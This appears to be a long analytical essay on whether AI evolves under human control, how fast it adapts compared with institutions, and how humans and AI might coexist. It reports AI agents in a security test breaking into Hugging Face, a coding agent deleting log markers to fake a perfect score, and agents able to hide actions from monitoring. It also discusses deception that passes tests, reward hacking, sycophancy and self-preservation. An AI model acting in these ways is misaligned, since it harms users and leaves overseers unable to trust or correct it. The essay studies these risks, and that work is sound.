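They consider today's AI domesticated because people decide which systems to release, change or delete. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers sometimes let programs mutate and compete inside a computer, a method that dates from the 1960s, but people still decide what happens to the results.

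AI would go feral if systems started copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. The copies would also have to vary for the systems to evolve, and most computer viruses make identical copies. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition among such systems could produce ones that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build more robots like themselves.

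Self-improving AI might fit neither description. Boudry and Friederich argue that a superintelligent system would plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. This is plausible for a single system but less so for a population. Business owners plan ahead too, and unprofitable businesses still close. If many self-designing systems competed for computers and electricity, the ones whose plans secured the most of these resources would become the most common, even if none had aimed to spread.

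### What people select for

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to erode safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that two dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power, became safer in competitive markets. Airlines depend on passengers' trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and led to costly settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although some critics predicted that companies would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly.

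These cases show that competition can reward safety when accidents are hard to hide and the company responsible has to pay for them. Both industries also have strict regulators. It is less clear that these conditions will hold for AI. A plane crash is obvious within hours, but people may not notice for years that they can no longer do the work they have handed over to AI.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators may fail to foresee how it could go wrong, and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. They argue that neither difference would favour selfish systems, because a wide range of uses also means a wide range of tests and requirements, and farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But this ignorance had dangers, and they acknowledge that breeding sometimes made potatoes poisonous.

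In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes a stronger claim about human selection. He thinks that AI lacks any drive to survive because people select it for usefulness. A thirsty animal looks for water because natural selection eliminated animals that didn't, but Heylighen argues that when a data centre loses power, the AI running there stops and does nothing to get the power back. He expects AI to be submissive or sycophantic, meaning that it flatters its users and tells them what they want to hear.

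Training can have the same effect within a single model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Heylighen regards reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error behind evolution. If people prefer answers that agree with them to answers that correct them, training will make the model more agreeable, even if none of them would have asked for a model that flatters them.

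Heylighen does not measure what users choose. Still, flattery is a well-known fault of chatbots, and selection for approval explains it better than selection for dominance. Sycophancy can also do serious harm. Heylighen cites cases in which people became paranoid, developed psychosis or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their unhealthy thinking.

Whether a sycophantic chatbot is selfish depends on the definition. A chatbot that becomes popular by reinforcing its users' delusions is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, because it spreads in a way that harms them. Boudry and Friederich call an AI system selfish only if its own survival is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want, and a chatbot can flatter users without having that goal. Sycophancy therefore gives little reason to fear that AI will seek power for itself, but it is good evidence that human selection can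 spread traits that are bad for humans.

### Breeding something cleverer than the breeder

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge. Like Boudry and Friederich, they distinguish breeding from blind selection, but they doubt that people can breed AI safely for long.

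Breeders usually select for traits that don't affect how well people can control the animals. Breeding cows for milk, for example, doesn't make them better at opening gates. But developers select AI systems for intelligence. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this will make the systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

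Boudry replied in May 2026 in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, and in a fuller version on his own site. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from either programmers or thousands of generations of blind selection.

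Chess programs show that ability and ambition are separate, but they are a poor test of the worry, because skill at chess doesn't help a system get past a security check, while skill at programming and persuasion does. Greater ability can also change what spreads without changing what anyone wants. In the earlier example, people caught 20 per cent of the rule-breaking agents in each generation, and those agents almost disappeared. If cleverer agents were better at hiding, so that people caught only 5 per cent, rule-breaking would spread even though customers disliked it as much as before.

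Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can copy and modify those models. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, a social media platform may select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals may select for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog owners had no central breeding programme either. He expects breeders with different tastes to select for different traits, making it less likely that all AI becomes selfish. If some AI does harm, he blames the people who wanted it that way, as with tobacco companies that made cigarettes more addictive.

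This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI is already undergoing blind selection. It is a weaker answer to the displacement argument, in which companies could hand over one decision after another to AI while still controlling every system's reproduction. Having many breeders also makes it less likely that every AI system will be dangerous, but more likely that at least one will be.

### What testing can miss

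PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism with a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails badly once in a million uses. Then 10,000 tests would have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia. That is true, but millions of copies of an AI system can share the same hidden fault, so it could harm far more people than a fault in one dog.

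Deception would make testing even less reliable. A system that understood how people were selecting it might behave well until people stopped watching. Boudry and Friederich think this objection comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a system would already have to be selfish to protect itself in this way. They add that deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

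The charge of circularity is too strong. Natural selection explains why the descendants of the first resistant louse became common, not why that louse was resistant. Likewise, a deceptive tendency could first appear by accident in training and then spread because tests removed the systems that deceived people clumsily. Boudry and Friederich have a stronger case when they ask for evidence of a gradual build-up, which Müller and colleagues do not provide.

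Boudry also denies that language models really deceive anyone. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions, but its genes spread because the eyes fool birds. He argues that nothing comparable happens to a language model after its release, because its future spread does not depend on whether it fools a particular user. If it threatens or lies in a test, it is, in his view, continuing the kind of story that appears in its training data.

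This distinguishes language models from moths after training, but the distinction is less convincing during training. If people reward a false answer because it sounds right, training makes that kind of answer more common. Training favours a way of answering rather than a whole system that wants to survive, but it can still produce a habit of misleading people, which can harm users even if the model has no motive.

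Boudry is more hopeful. He argues that developers retrain a model when they discover such behaviour, so deception lowers its chances of being copied. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. Domestication would raise these scores, but so would models only becoming better at recognising tests, so the scores alone can't show that models are being domesticated.

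### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues use the term "ecosystem" for conditions in which programs reproduce without a breeder. Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, created such conditions inside a computer. Its small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and no one set a goal for them. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then more parasites evolved that exploited the first ones. Blind selection can therefore produce cheating even in programs without intelligence. But Tierra's programs ran in a sealed environment and could copy themselves from the start.

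The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is closer to current AI development. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. The system picks an agent from the archive, makes a modified copy, and tests the copy on programming problems. It keeps the copy if it works and does something interesting. Since the agents are programs, getting better at programming also helps them make better modifications.

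Müller and colleagues see such systems as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the bug-fixing tasks and coding exercises that largely determine which agents reproduce. The agents also do not find their own computers or keep running after the researchers stop the experiment.

Boudry is right to classify this as breeding. The people running it choose the test but do not approve each change, so they control what evolves only indirectly. Heylighen describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. If agents were selected by score, an agent that found such a shortcut would leave more descendants. People would still control reproduction, but they would be breeding agents to exploit the test instead of to do what they wanted.

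### How AI might escape the breeder

Writers on both sides think AI could move from breeding to uncontrolled evolution, but they expect different routes. Hendrycks describes a gradual transfer that doesn't require any system to escape. People let AI systems develop new ones because it is cheaper and faster, and eventually human preferences no longer have much effect on the result.

Boudry and Friederich watch for a loss of control over the copying of AI systems. Someone might release self-replicating systems by mistake, or a malicious person might set up a contest like the one in Domingos's robot park. Boudry now thinks such a release will probably happen eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

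Müller and colleagues add that a system able to mislead or blackmail people could use them to gain more abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations that its copies inherit. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, though they accept that this was not the result of evolution. They argue that people must keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, because partial control would select for systems that evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The comparison applies best to systems that already copy themselves, because a program that can't reproduce can't pass on an ability to evade control.

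It would help to know when AI is getting close to this point. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't make much use of the distinction between breeding and ecosystems unless somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. Possible measures include what share of a system's copies a person approved, whether changes carry over to later copies, and how long the copies keep running after someone orders their deletion.

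Boudry doubts that feral AI would be a catastrophe. People have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and he expects obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. He rejects the comparison with mammoths because mammoths had no such intelligent allies. One reader of his essay adds that feral dogs keep much of the temperament that people bred into their ancestors, so AI descended from obedient systems might stay fairly obedient for some time.

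Boudry also relies on the claim that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. This is weaker support, because the exceptions tend to be parasites with other hosts to live on, such as the chytrid fungus. Feral AI would live on computers and electricity, so its closest equivalent to a host might be a data centre rather than a person. Müller and his co-authors expect any efficient self-replicating system eventually to divert resources that people need. They also point out that such a system need not be cleverer than people, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without a brain.

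### Humans and AI as one individual

The dispute so far has assumed that humans and AI remain separate, but *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) raises the possibility that they might merge. The usual comparison is the complex cell, which began with one microbe living inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are now mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The two became one evolutionary individual because they reproduce together, so anything that helps the cell leave descendants also helps its mitochondria.

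People and AI do not form a joint lineage today. Children do not inherit their parents' chatbots, and a company can copy a model without anyone having a child. AI could still influence human evolution, for instance if dating apps affected who had children together. But for a joint lineage to form, people and AI would have to reproduce as a unit. For example, families might hand down AI systems that developed alongside each child, until neither could function without the other.

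Such systems would not be feral, because their reproduction would depend on human reproduction, and they would not be a separate successor that pushed humans aside. But a merger can be very unequal. Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of their genes and cannot live outside the cell. In a merger with AI, humans could be in the mitochondria's position.

### Harm without natural selection

A single capable system with a harmful goal could be dangerous even if no AI ever evolved. Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources, now known as instrumental convergence, needs only one agent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument out of their paper because it does not depend on natural selection. Omohundro's argument would therefore still need an answer even if they are right about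 domestication and have answered Hendrycks.

Boudry and Heylighen also reject instrumental convergence, but they need separate arguments to do so. Boudry thinks its believers mistake a program's narrow targets for an animal's lasting drives. He says a language model will never do anything without a prompt. Heylighen argues that a machine that relentlessly maximises one goal is impossible, because no computer could work out the value of every possible outcome in the real world. However, a system doesn't need to evaluate every outcome to recognise that being switched off would prevent it from finishing a task. People also increasingly run AI as agents that work through long tasks on their own, rather than as chatbots that answer one question at a time.

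Another reader of Boudry's essay cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader sees a functional kind of self-preservation and replication in their behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. If so, trying to do well on a test was enough to lead the agents to attack a real company, without an evolved drive to survive.

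## How much faster does AI change than people and institutions?

Developers can change AI systems quickly whether or not those systems ever evolve by blind selection. How large an advantage this gives AI depends on the kind of human change it is compared with. Human genes take thousands of years to change much and laws take several years, but people can drop a habit in a week.

### Three ways to adapt

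Lo and Zhao's comparison of Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution, revised in November 2026, is the most precise attempt to quantify how much learning and deliberate search speed up adaptation. As an example of their model, suppose insects lay their eggs either in the sun or in the shade. In a hot year only the eggs in the shade hatch, and in a cool year only those in the sun. A lineage that always lays in the shade dies out in the first cool year. Lo and Zhao prove that a lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of eggs it lays in the shade equals the probability of a hot year.

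Growth regret is the growth a lineage loses by doing anything else. If p is the probability of a hot year and f is the share of eggs in the shade, then

regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the climate changes so that 60 per cent of years are hot instead of 40 per cent. Insects that still lay 40 per cent of their eggs in the shade now have a regret of 0.081, which means their lineage typically falls about 8 per cent further behind a well-adapted one in each generation. If the two lineages start out the same size, the poorly adapted one is typically less than half as large as the other after ten generations. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the share of eggs laid in the shade and the share of hot years, so a population has to close about nine tenths of that gap to cut its regret to 1 per cent of the starting value.

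Lo and Zhao start with a population in which one individual in 10,000 behaves in the new best way and the rest follow the old way. They then let the population adapt by each of the three mechanisms. In the Darwinian case, the few well-adapted individuals have to outbreed the rest. In the Lamarckian case, learning closes a fixed fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation. In the agent-directed case, the agent first tries n variants, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then closes a fraction λ of what remains.

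In the simulation, λ is 10 per cent, ρ is 50 per cent, and the agent tries only one variant per generation. The table gives the results from 200,000 simulated histories. The regret of the old behaviour, Δ, is 0.081, and the average contribution of the best variant, G, is 0.307.

| Mechanism | Formula for the adaptation rate | Rate in the simulation | Generations to cut regret to 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
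|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.162 | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

In the long run, regret falls by about 15 per cent per generation at the Darwinian rate, 19 per cent at the Lamarckian rate and 56 per cent at the agent-directed rate.

The first two rates are close, but Darwinian adaptation takes more than six times as long. Most of the extra time passes while the well-adapted lineage, which starts at one in 10,000, is still too rare to make a difference. If it had started at a tenth of the population, the same formulas would give roughly 60 generations instead of 145. So the large gap between Darwinian evolution and the others is partly due to how rare Lo and Zhao made the well-adapted lineage at the start.

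Inherited learning isn't always faster than natural selection either. With these numbers, the proof that it is faster requires λ to be above 7.8 per cent. Lamarckian adaptation took two generations with λ at 90 per cent, but 223 when Lo and Zhao lowered λ to 1 per cent, which was longer than natural selection took.

Trying more variants per generation has diminishing returns. With five variants instead of one, the agent needs 4.1 generations to cut its regret to 1 per cent, and with twenty it still needs about 3.7. Even the best variant can close only half of the gap, so beyond a certain point the extra variants are nearly identical attempts. If each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, using five per generation takes the fewest resources overall.

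The most important assumption in Lo and Zhao's theorem is that the population always searches in roughly the right direction, so every variant is an improvement, though some are better than others. In real research, most ideas fail and some make things worse.

### Searching toward the wrong target

In a second result, Lo and Zhao drop part of this assumption by letting the evaluator reward the wrong behaviour, so search and learning both move the agent toward a false target. The agent approaches that target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner.

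Suppose the insects do best with 60 per cent of their eggs in the shade, but the evaluator gives its highest score to 70 per cent. An agent that starts at 40 per cent improves until it reaches 60 per cent. After that, its score keeps rising while its true growth rate falls. It ends up with a regret of 0.023, more than a quarter of its initial regret, and further search will not remove it.

Natural selection can still correct the population, because the few individuals that always lay 60 per cent of their eggs in the shade leave about 2 per cent more offspring per generation. But starting from one in 10,000, they would need roughly 400 generations to make up half of the population. The correction takes longer when the evaluator's mistake is smaller.

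Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of self-modifying coding agents. Researchers used markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent had falsely reported using a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

This result complicates the premise that AI changes faster than people and institutions. If developers judge AI systems by tests that capture only part of what matters, the systems may improve quickly on the tests but much more slowly at running a company or a government. That would make displacement less likely. But people may also trust the test scores and hand over work to systems that have learned to look competent.

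### From generations to years

Lo and Zhao measure time in generations, and the conversion to years here is not theirs. If a human generation lasts 25 years, 145 generations of Darwinian evolution take 3,625 years. If an AI generation lasts three to twelve months, 6.2 generations of agent-directed evolution take between 1.6 and 6.2 years. Under these assumptions, AI adapts roughly 600 to 2,300 times as fast as humans.

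That ratio leaves out cultural evolution, so it is not a sound basis for predicting whether humans will adjust to AI. The archaeologist Charles Perreault compared how fast human technologies and animal bodies had changed, and reported in 2012 that culture changes faster, even after adjusting for differences in generation time. He also found that change looks faster when measured over shorter periods, which is a reason for caution in comparing a few years of AI progress with centuries of human history.

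People can apply what they learn within their own lifetimes, without any change to their genes. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and British regulators authorised a vaccine against it that December. This took less time than some AI generations.

We can treat people as Lamarckian learners in Lo and Zhao's sense, but with shorter cycles. This table's cycle lengths and learning rates for laws and firms are invented for illustration.

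| Who adapts | Length of a cycle | Gap closed per cycle | Time to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, through genes alone | 25 years | – | 3,625 years |
| Humans, if only parents taught and only children learned | 25 years | 10% | 550 years |
| A country that revises a law cautiously | 5 years | 10% | 110 years |
| A country that revises a law boldly | 5 years | 50% | 20 years |
| A firm that reorganises boldly | 1 year | 50% | 4 years |
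| AI, through search and learning | 3–12 months | Varies | 1.6–6.2 years |

How quickly people and institutions adapt depends about as much on how much they change at each revision as on how often they revise. A bold firm can keep up with AI here, but a cautious legislature will fall far behind.

The table is based on a single change in conditions, but AI developers won't stop after one model. Suppose AI changes the best way to run a hospital by the same amount every year. A hospital that closes half of the gap each year ends up one year's worth of change behind. One that closes a tenth of the gap each year ends up nine years' worth behind. Neither falls further behind as long as the pace is steady. Models of species tracking a warming climate show the same pattern. If the pace doubles, both lags double.

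### The pace of AI development

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for about a year it led an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many tests of language models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. November 2026 was unusually busy, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another.

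These figures show how closely the companies compete, which isn't quite the same as how fast AI changes. A model can take the lead by being slightly better than the previous leader. A company with no serious rivals might improve its models just as fast and never lose first place.

METR's time horizons measure the size of the improvements more directly. METR gives AI systems tasks that people have also done, mostly in software, and records how long the people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half of the time. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, or that it could replace an employee for a day. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on METR's original chart,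 an eightfold increase in a year.

However, each doubling of an AI's time horizon does not necessarily represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Going from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than going from half an hour to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend look less impressive, and it means that models that kept doubling their horizons past half an hour were probably improving faster than before.

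A more serious doubt is that the tasks leave out work that is hard to check. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can use such tasks to train and test models. Choosing a research question is harder to use this way, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's own researchers. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

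The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's published data on the work its staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that real work is messy. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and four months is a short period for judging a trend. Data on real work still matters here, because displacement requires AI to do the work people do rather than the tasks that are easy to score.

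### Laws and firms

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, and the act came into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow sixteenfold during the shorter postponement, which lasts 16 months.

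Firms also change more slowly than AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That is long enough for two doublings on METR's chart. Large companies move faster. In a McKinsey survey published the same month, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of respondents who saw any effect on profits didn't change.

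Electric motors spread slowly too. They supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about another twenty years to reach half. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they gained much from the motors.

Slow adoption helps protect people from being displaced by AI, though it is often taken as a sign that they can't keep up. An AI system can't take over decisions in a firm that doesn't use it. If displacement happens through people handing over their work, it can't go faster than they hand it over, however fast the models improve. A slow legislature doesn't protect people this way, because developers can release a new model without waiting for a law about it.

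### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines societal adaptation as reducing the harm that a given AI capability does once it is available, without changing the capability or who has it. For example, if criminals use AI to write convincing messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords, a company can make the attacks harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private. It can also train staff to recognise the messages, so that fewer attacks succeed, and limit what each password opens, so that a successful attack does less damage. The paper applies the same approach to rigged elections, attacks on power grids, and the gradual loss of control to AI systems that make decisions.

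There are two reasons to think that restrictions on AI itself won't be enough. The first is that copying an ability gets cheaper once someone has shown it can be done. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The second is that people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Society has adapted to dangerous products before. In Britain, both smoking and the number of pedestrians hit by cars rose for a long time and then fell, partly because of laws and campaigns. But those improvements took decades, and cigarettes and cars changed much more slowly than AI does.

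In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can foresee a dangerous AI ability and when almost anyone can use it. During that time, hospitals can fix their software, governments can stockpile protective equipment, and companies that make DNA to order can start screening their customers. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of models that anyone can download, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting what the next models will be able to do.

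Models that anyone can download currently catch up with the best closed models after a short delay. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the downloadable models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026, up from three months in a similar comparison in October 2025. The true gap may be larger. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, revised its index in October to rely more on private tests, the gap between the two kinds of model widened from 3 points to 12. This might be because developers of downloadable models had done especially well on questions that were already public, although the company changed several other parts of the index at the same time.

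Four months is enough to patch a known software flaw, but not to rebuild a hospital's computer systems or develop a universal flu vaccine. A two-year buffer would require predicting a dangerous ability about 20 months before the first model had it. Toner accepts that her strategy might fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. She also limits it to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adapting gradually would work against machines more capable than humans, because people have no experience with them.

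Her doubt matters here because the displacement argument is mostly about the second kind of danger, which comes from the leading systems themselves. The buffer exists because leading developers have an ability before criminals do. Danger from the systems themselves would begin inside the company, before most people have heard of the model.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI could change faster if AI systems do more of their developers' work. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the company's computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and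 attributed most of it to AI, though human researchers still directed the work.

Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, yet progress only doubled. They may have overestimated, as people often do when they judge their own productivity. But both figures could also be roughly correct if AI sped up only part of the work. If AI does 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did its 55 per cent instantly, the job would go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still be waiting for long training runs, for new chips, or for someone to decide what to try next.

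This is the best argument that physical limits and human judgement will hold AI back. A power station or chip factory takes years to build, however good its design. But the same calculation shows that the limit weakens as AI does more of the work. If AI did 90 per cent of the work at the same twelvefold speed, progress would be almost six times as fast as without AI. The pace therefore depends heavily on how much of the work still needs people, and the models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that for now a good deal of it does.

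METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Mowshowitz thinks that a simple extrapolation puts this less than a year away, and that if it happens that quickly, everyone will probably die. The extrapolation is the weak part of his case because the trend is about a year old and comes from one company.

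His claim that companies have stronger models than the public can see is better supported. METR learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training had finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. They don't count as complete AI generations here because the company hadn't released them, but they suggest that three months to a year may already be too long an estimate for the cycle inside a leading developer. They also shorten the time people have to adapt, because a legislator who studies the newest public model may be studying one that its developer has already replaced several times.

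People could also use AI to speed up their institutions. A regulator with AI assistants could examine more models, and a ministry could draft rules in days. This would narrow the gap, but it would also give AI some of the decisions that, according to the displacement argument, humans would lose to it.

### Pausing

If people can't adapt as fast as AI changes, they can try to slow AI down. OpenAI did this on its own twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave OpenAI's two reasons: its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited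 access to the internet, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted as the second pause in three months.

OpenAI's September pause in frontier training lasted less than a month. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company cut its training systems off from the internet, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October. Less than seven weeks later, it released another flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

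The pauses show that a leading company can stop despite competition, which is often said to be impossible. OpenAI stopped while its rivals carried on, but its aim was to repair its own security, which it could do in weeks. Legislators or hospitals would need a pause of years to catch up, and a company that stopped alone for that long would lose its lead.

That is why some people want companies and countries to slow down together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Their opposition matters because Nvidia sells most of the chips developers use and most of the leading companies are in the United States.

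*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for "building the brakes", which means developing the ability to slow AI development even without being sure it must slow down. On this view, someone who admits that human survival might depend on holding back, but refuses to prepare for it, is in effect planning to die if it does. The argument for having a brake is persuasive, because an unneeded brake does much less harm than a missing one, but it doesn't settle who should control the brake or how to stop governments from using it against competitors they dislike.

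People can use a brake without being as fast as AI, which is a clear advantage over every form of adaptation discussed so far. They only have to notice the danger while they can still act. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it relies on, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

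## Under what conditions could humans and AI coexist?

In April 2023, shortly after Hendrycks published his argument that natural selection favours AI over humans, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument contained no formal model. Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that economics and evolutionary biology are full of such models, so someone who puts the chance of doom above 80 per cent should be able to produce one. He wanted the model to include two simple ideas. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can tie an AI system's rewards to its results, as they do with employees, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

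Cowen had a point, because Hendrycks supported the step from selection to selfishness mainly with examples. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao published a preprint with a model that includes versions of both his ideas. It has not been peer reviewed, and they disclose that chatbots supplied some of the derivations, so it would be good for other mathematicians to check the proofs. In the model, coexistence depends mainly on how accurately people reward helpful systems and how well AI can manage without people.

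### Helping humans as insurance

The individuals in the model are AI instances, each defined as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A self-directed instance spends all its earnings on making more copies of itself. An instance counts as aligned, whatever its goals, if it gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. The aligned share of a lineage is the fraction of its instances that are aligned, and later versions inherit this share.

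Dependence on people favors AI lineages that help people only if people treat those lineages better than the others. AI systems that depend on people may gain from keeping them healthy and rich, as Butler expected, but every lineage shares that gain. If one lineage runs hospitals and its rival doesn't, both can use the engineers whose lives the hospitals saved, but the rival grows faster because it spends no resources on hospitals.

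In the model, this better treatment matters most after a shared failure. A lineage's instances may all use the same weights, data centres or power supply, so one fault can stop them all. Suppose no instance can recover without people, and people restore only aligned instances. A fully self-directed lineage then grows fastest in normal times but dies out at the first failure, while a fully aligned lineage gets the most help after a failure but grows slowly the rest of the time. A mixture does best in the long run because its aligned instances let it survive failures and its self-directed instances speed up its growth between them.

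The table compares five lineages that start at the same size. Helping people costs an instance 10 per cent of its earnings, and a shared failure occurs in two of the 100 generations.

| Aligned share | Size after 100 generations, relative to the largest lineage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

Lo and Zhao prove that natural selection favours an aligned share of

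f* = p/c, or 1 if p/c is larger than 1

where p is the probability of a shared failure in any one generation. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, that is 20 per cent, the best lineage in the table. If failures were ten times rarer, it would be only 2 per cent. More reliable AI would therefore have less reason to help people, just as someone whose house can't burn down has little reason to buy fire insurance.

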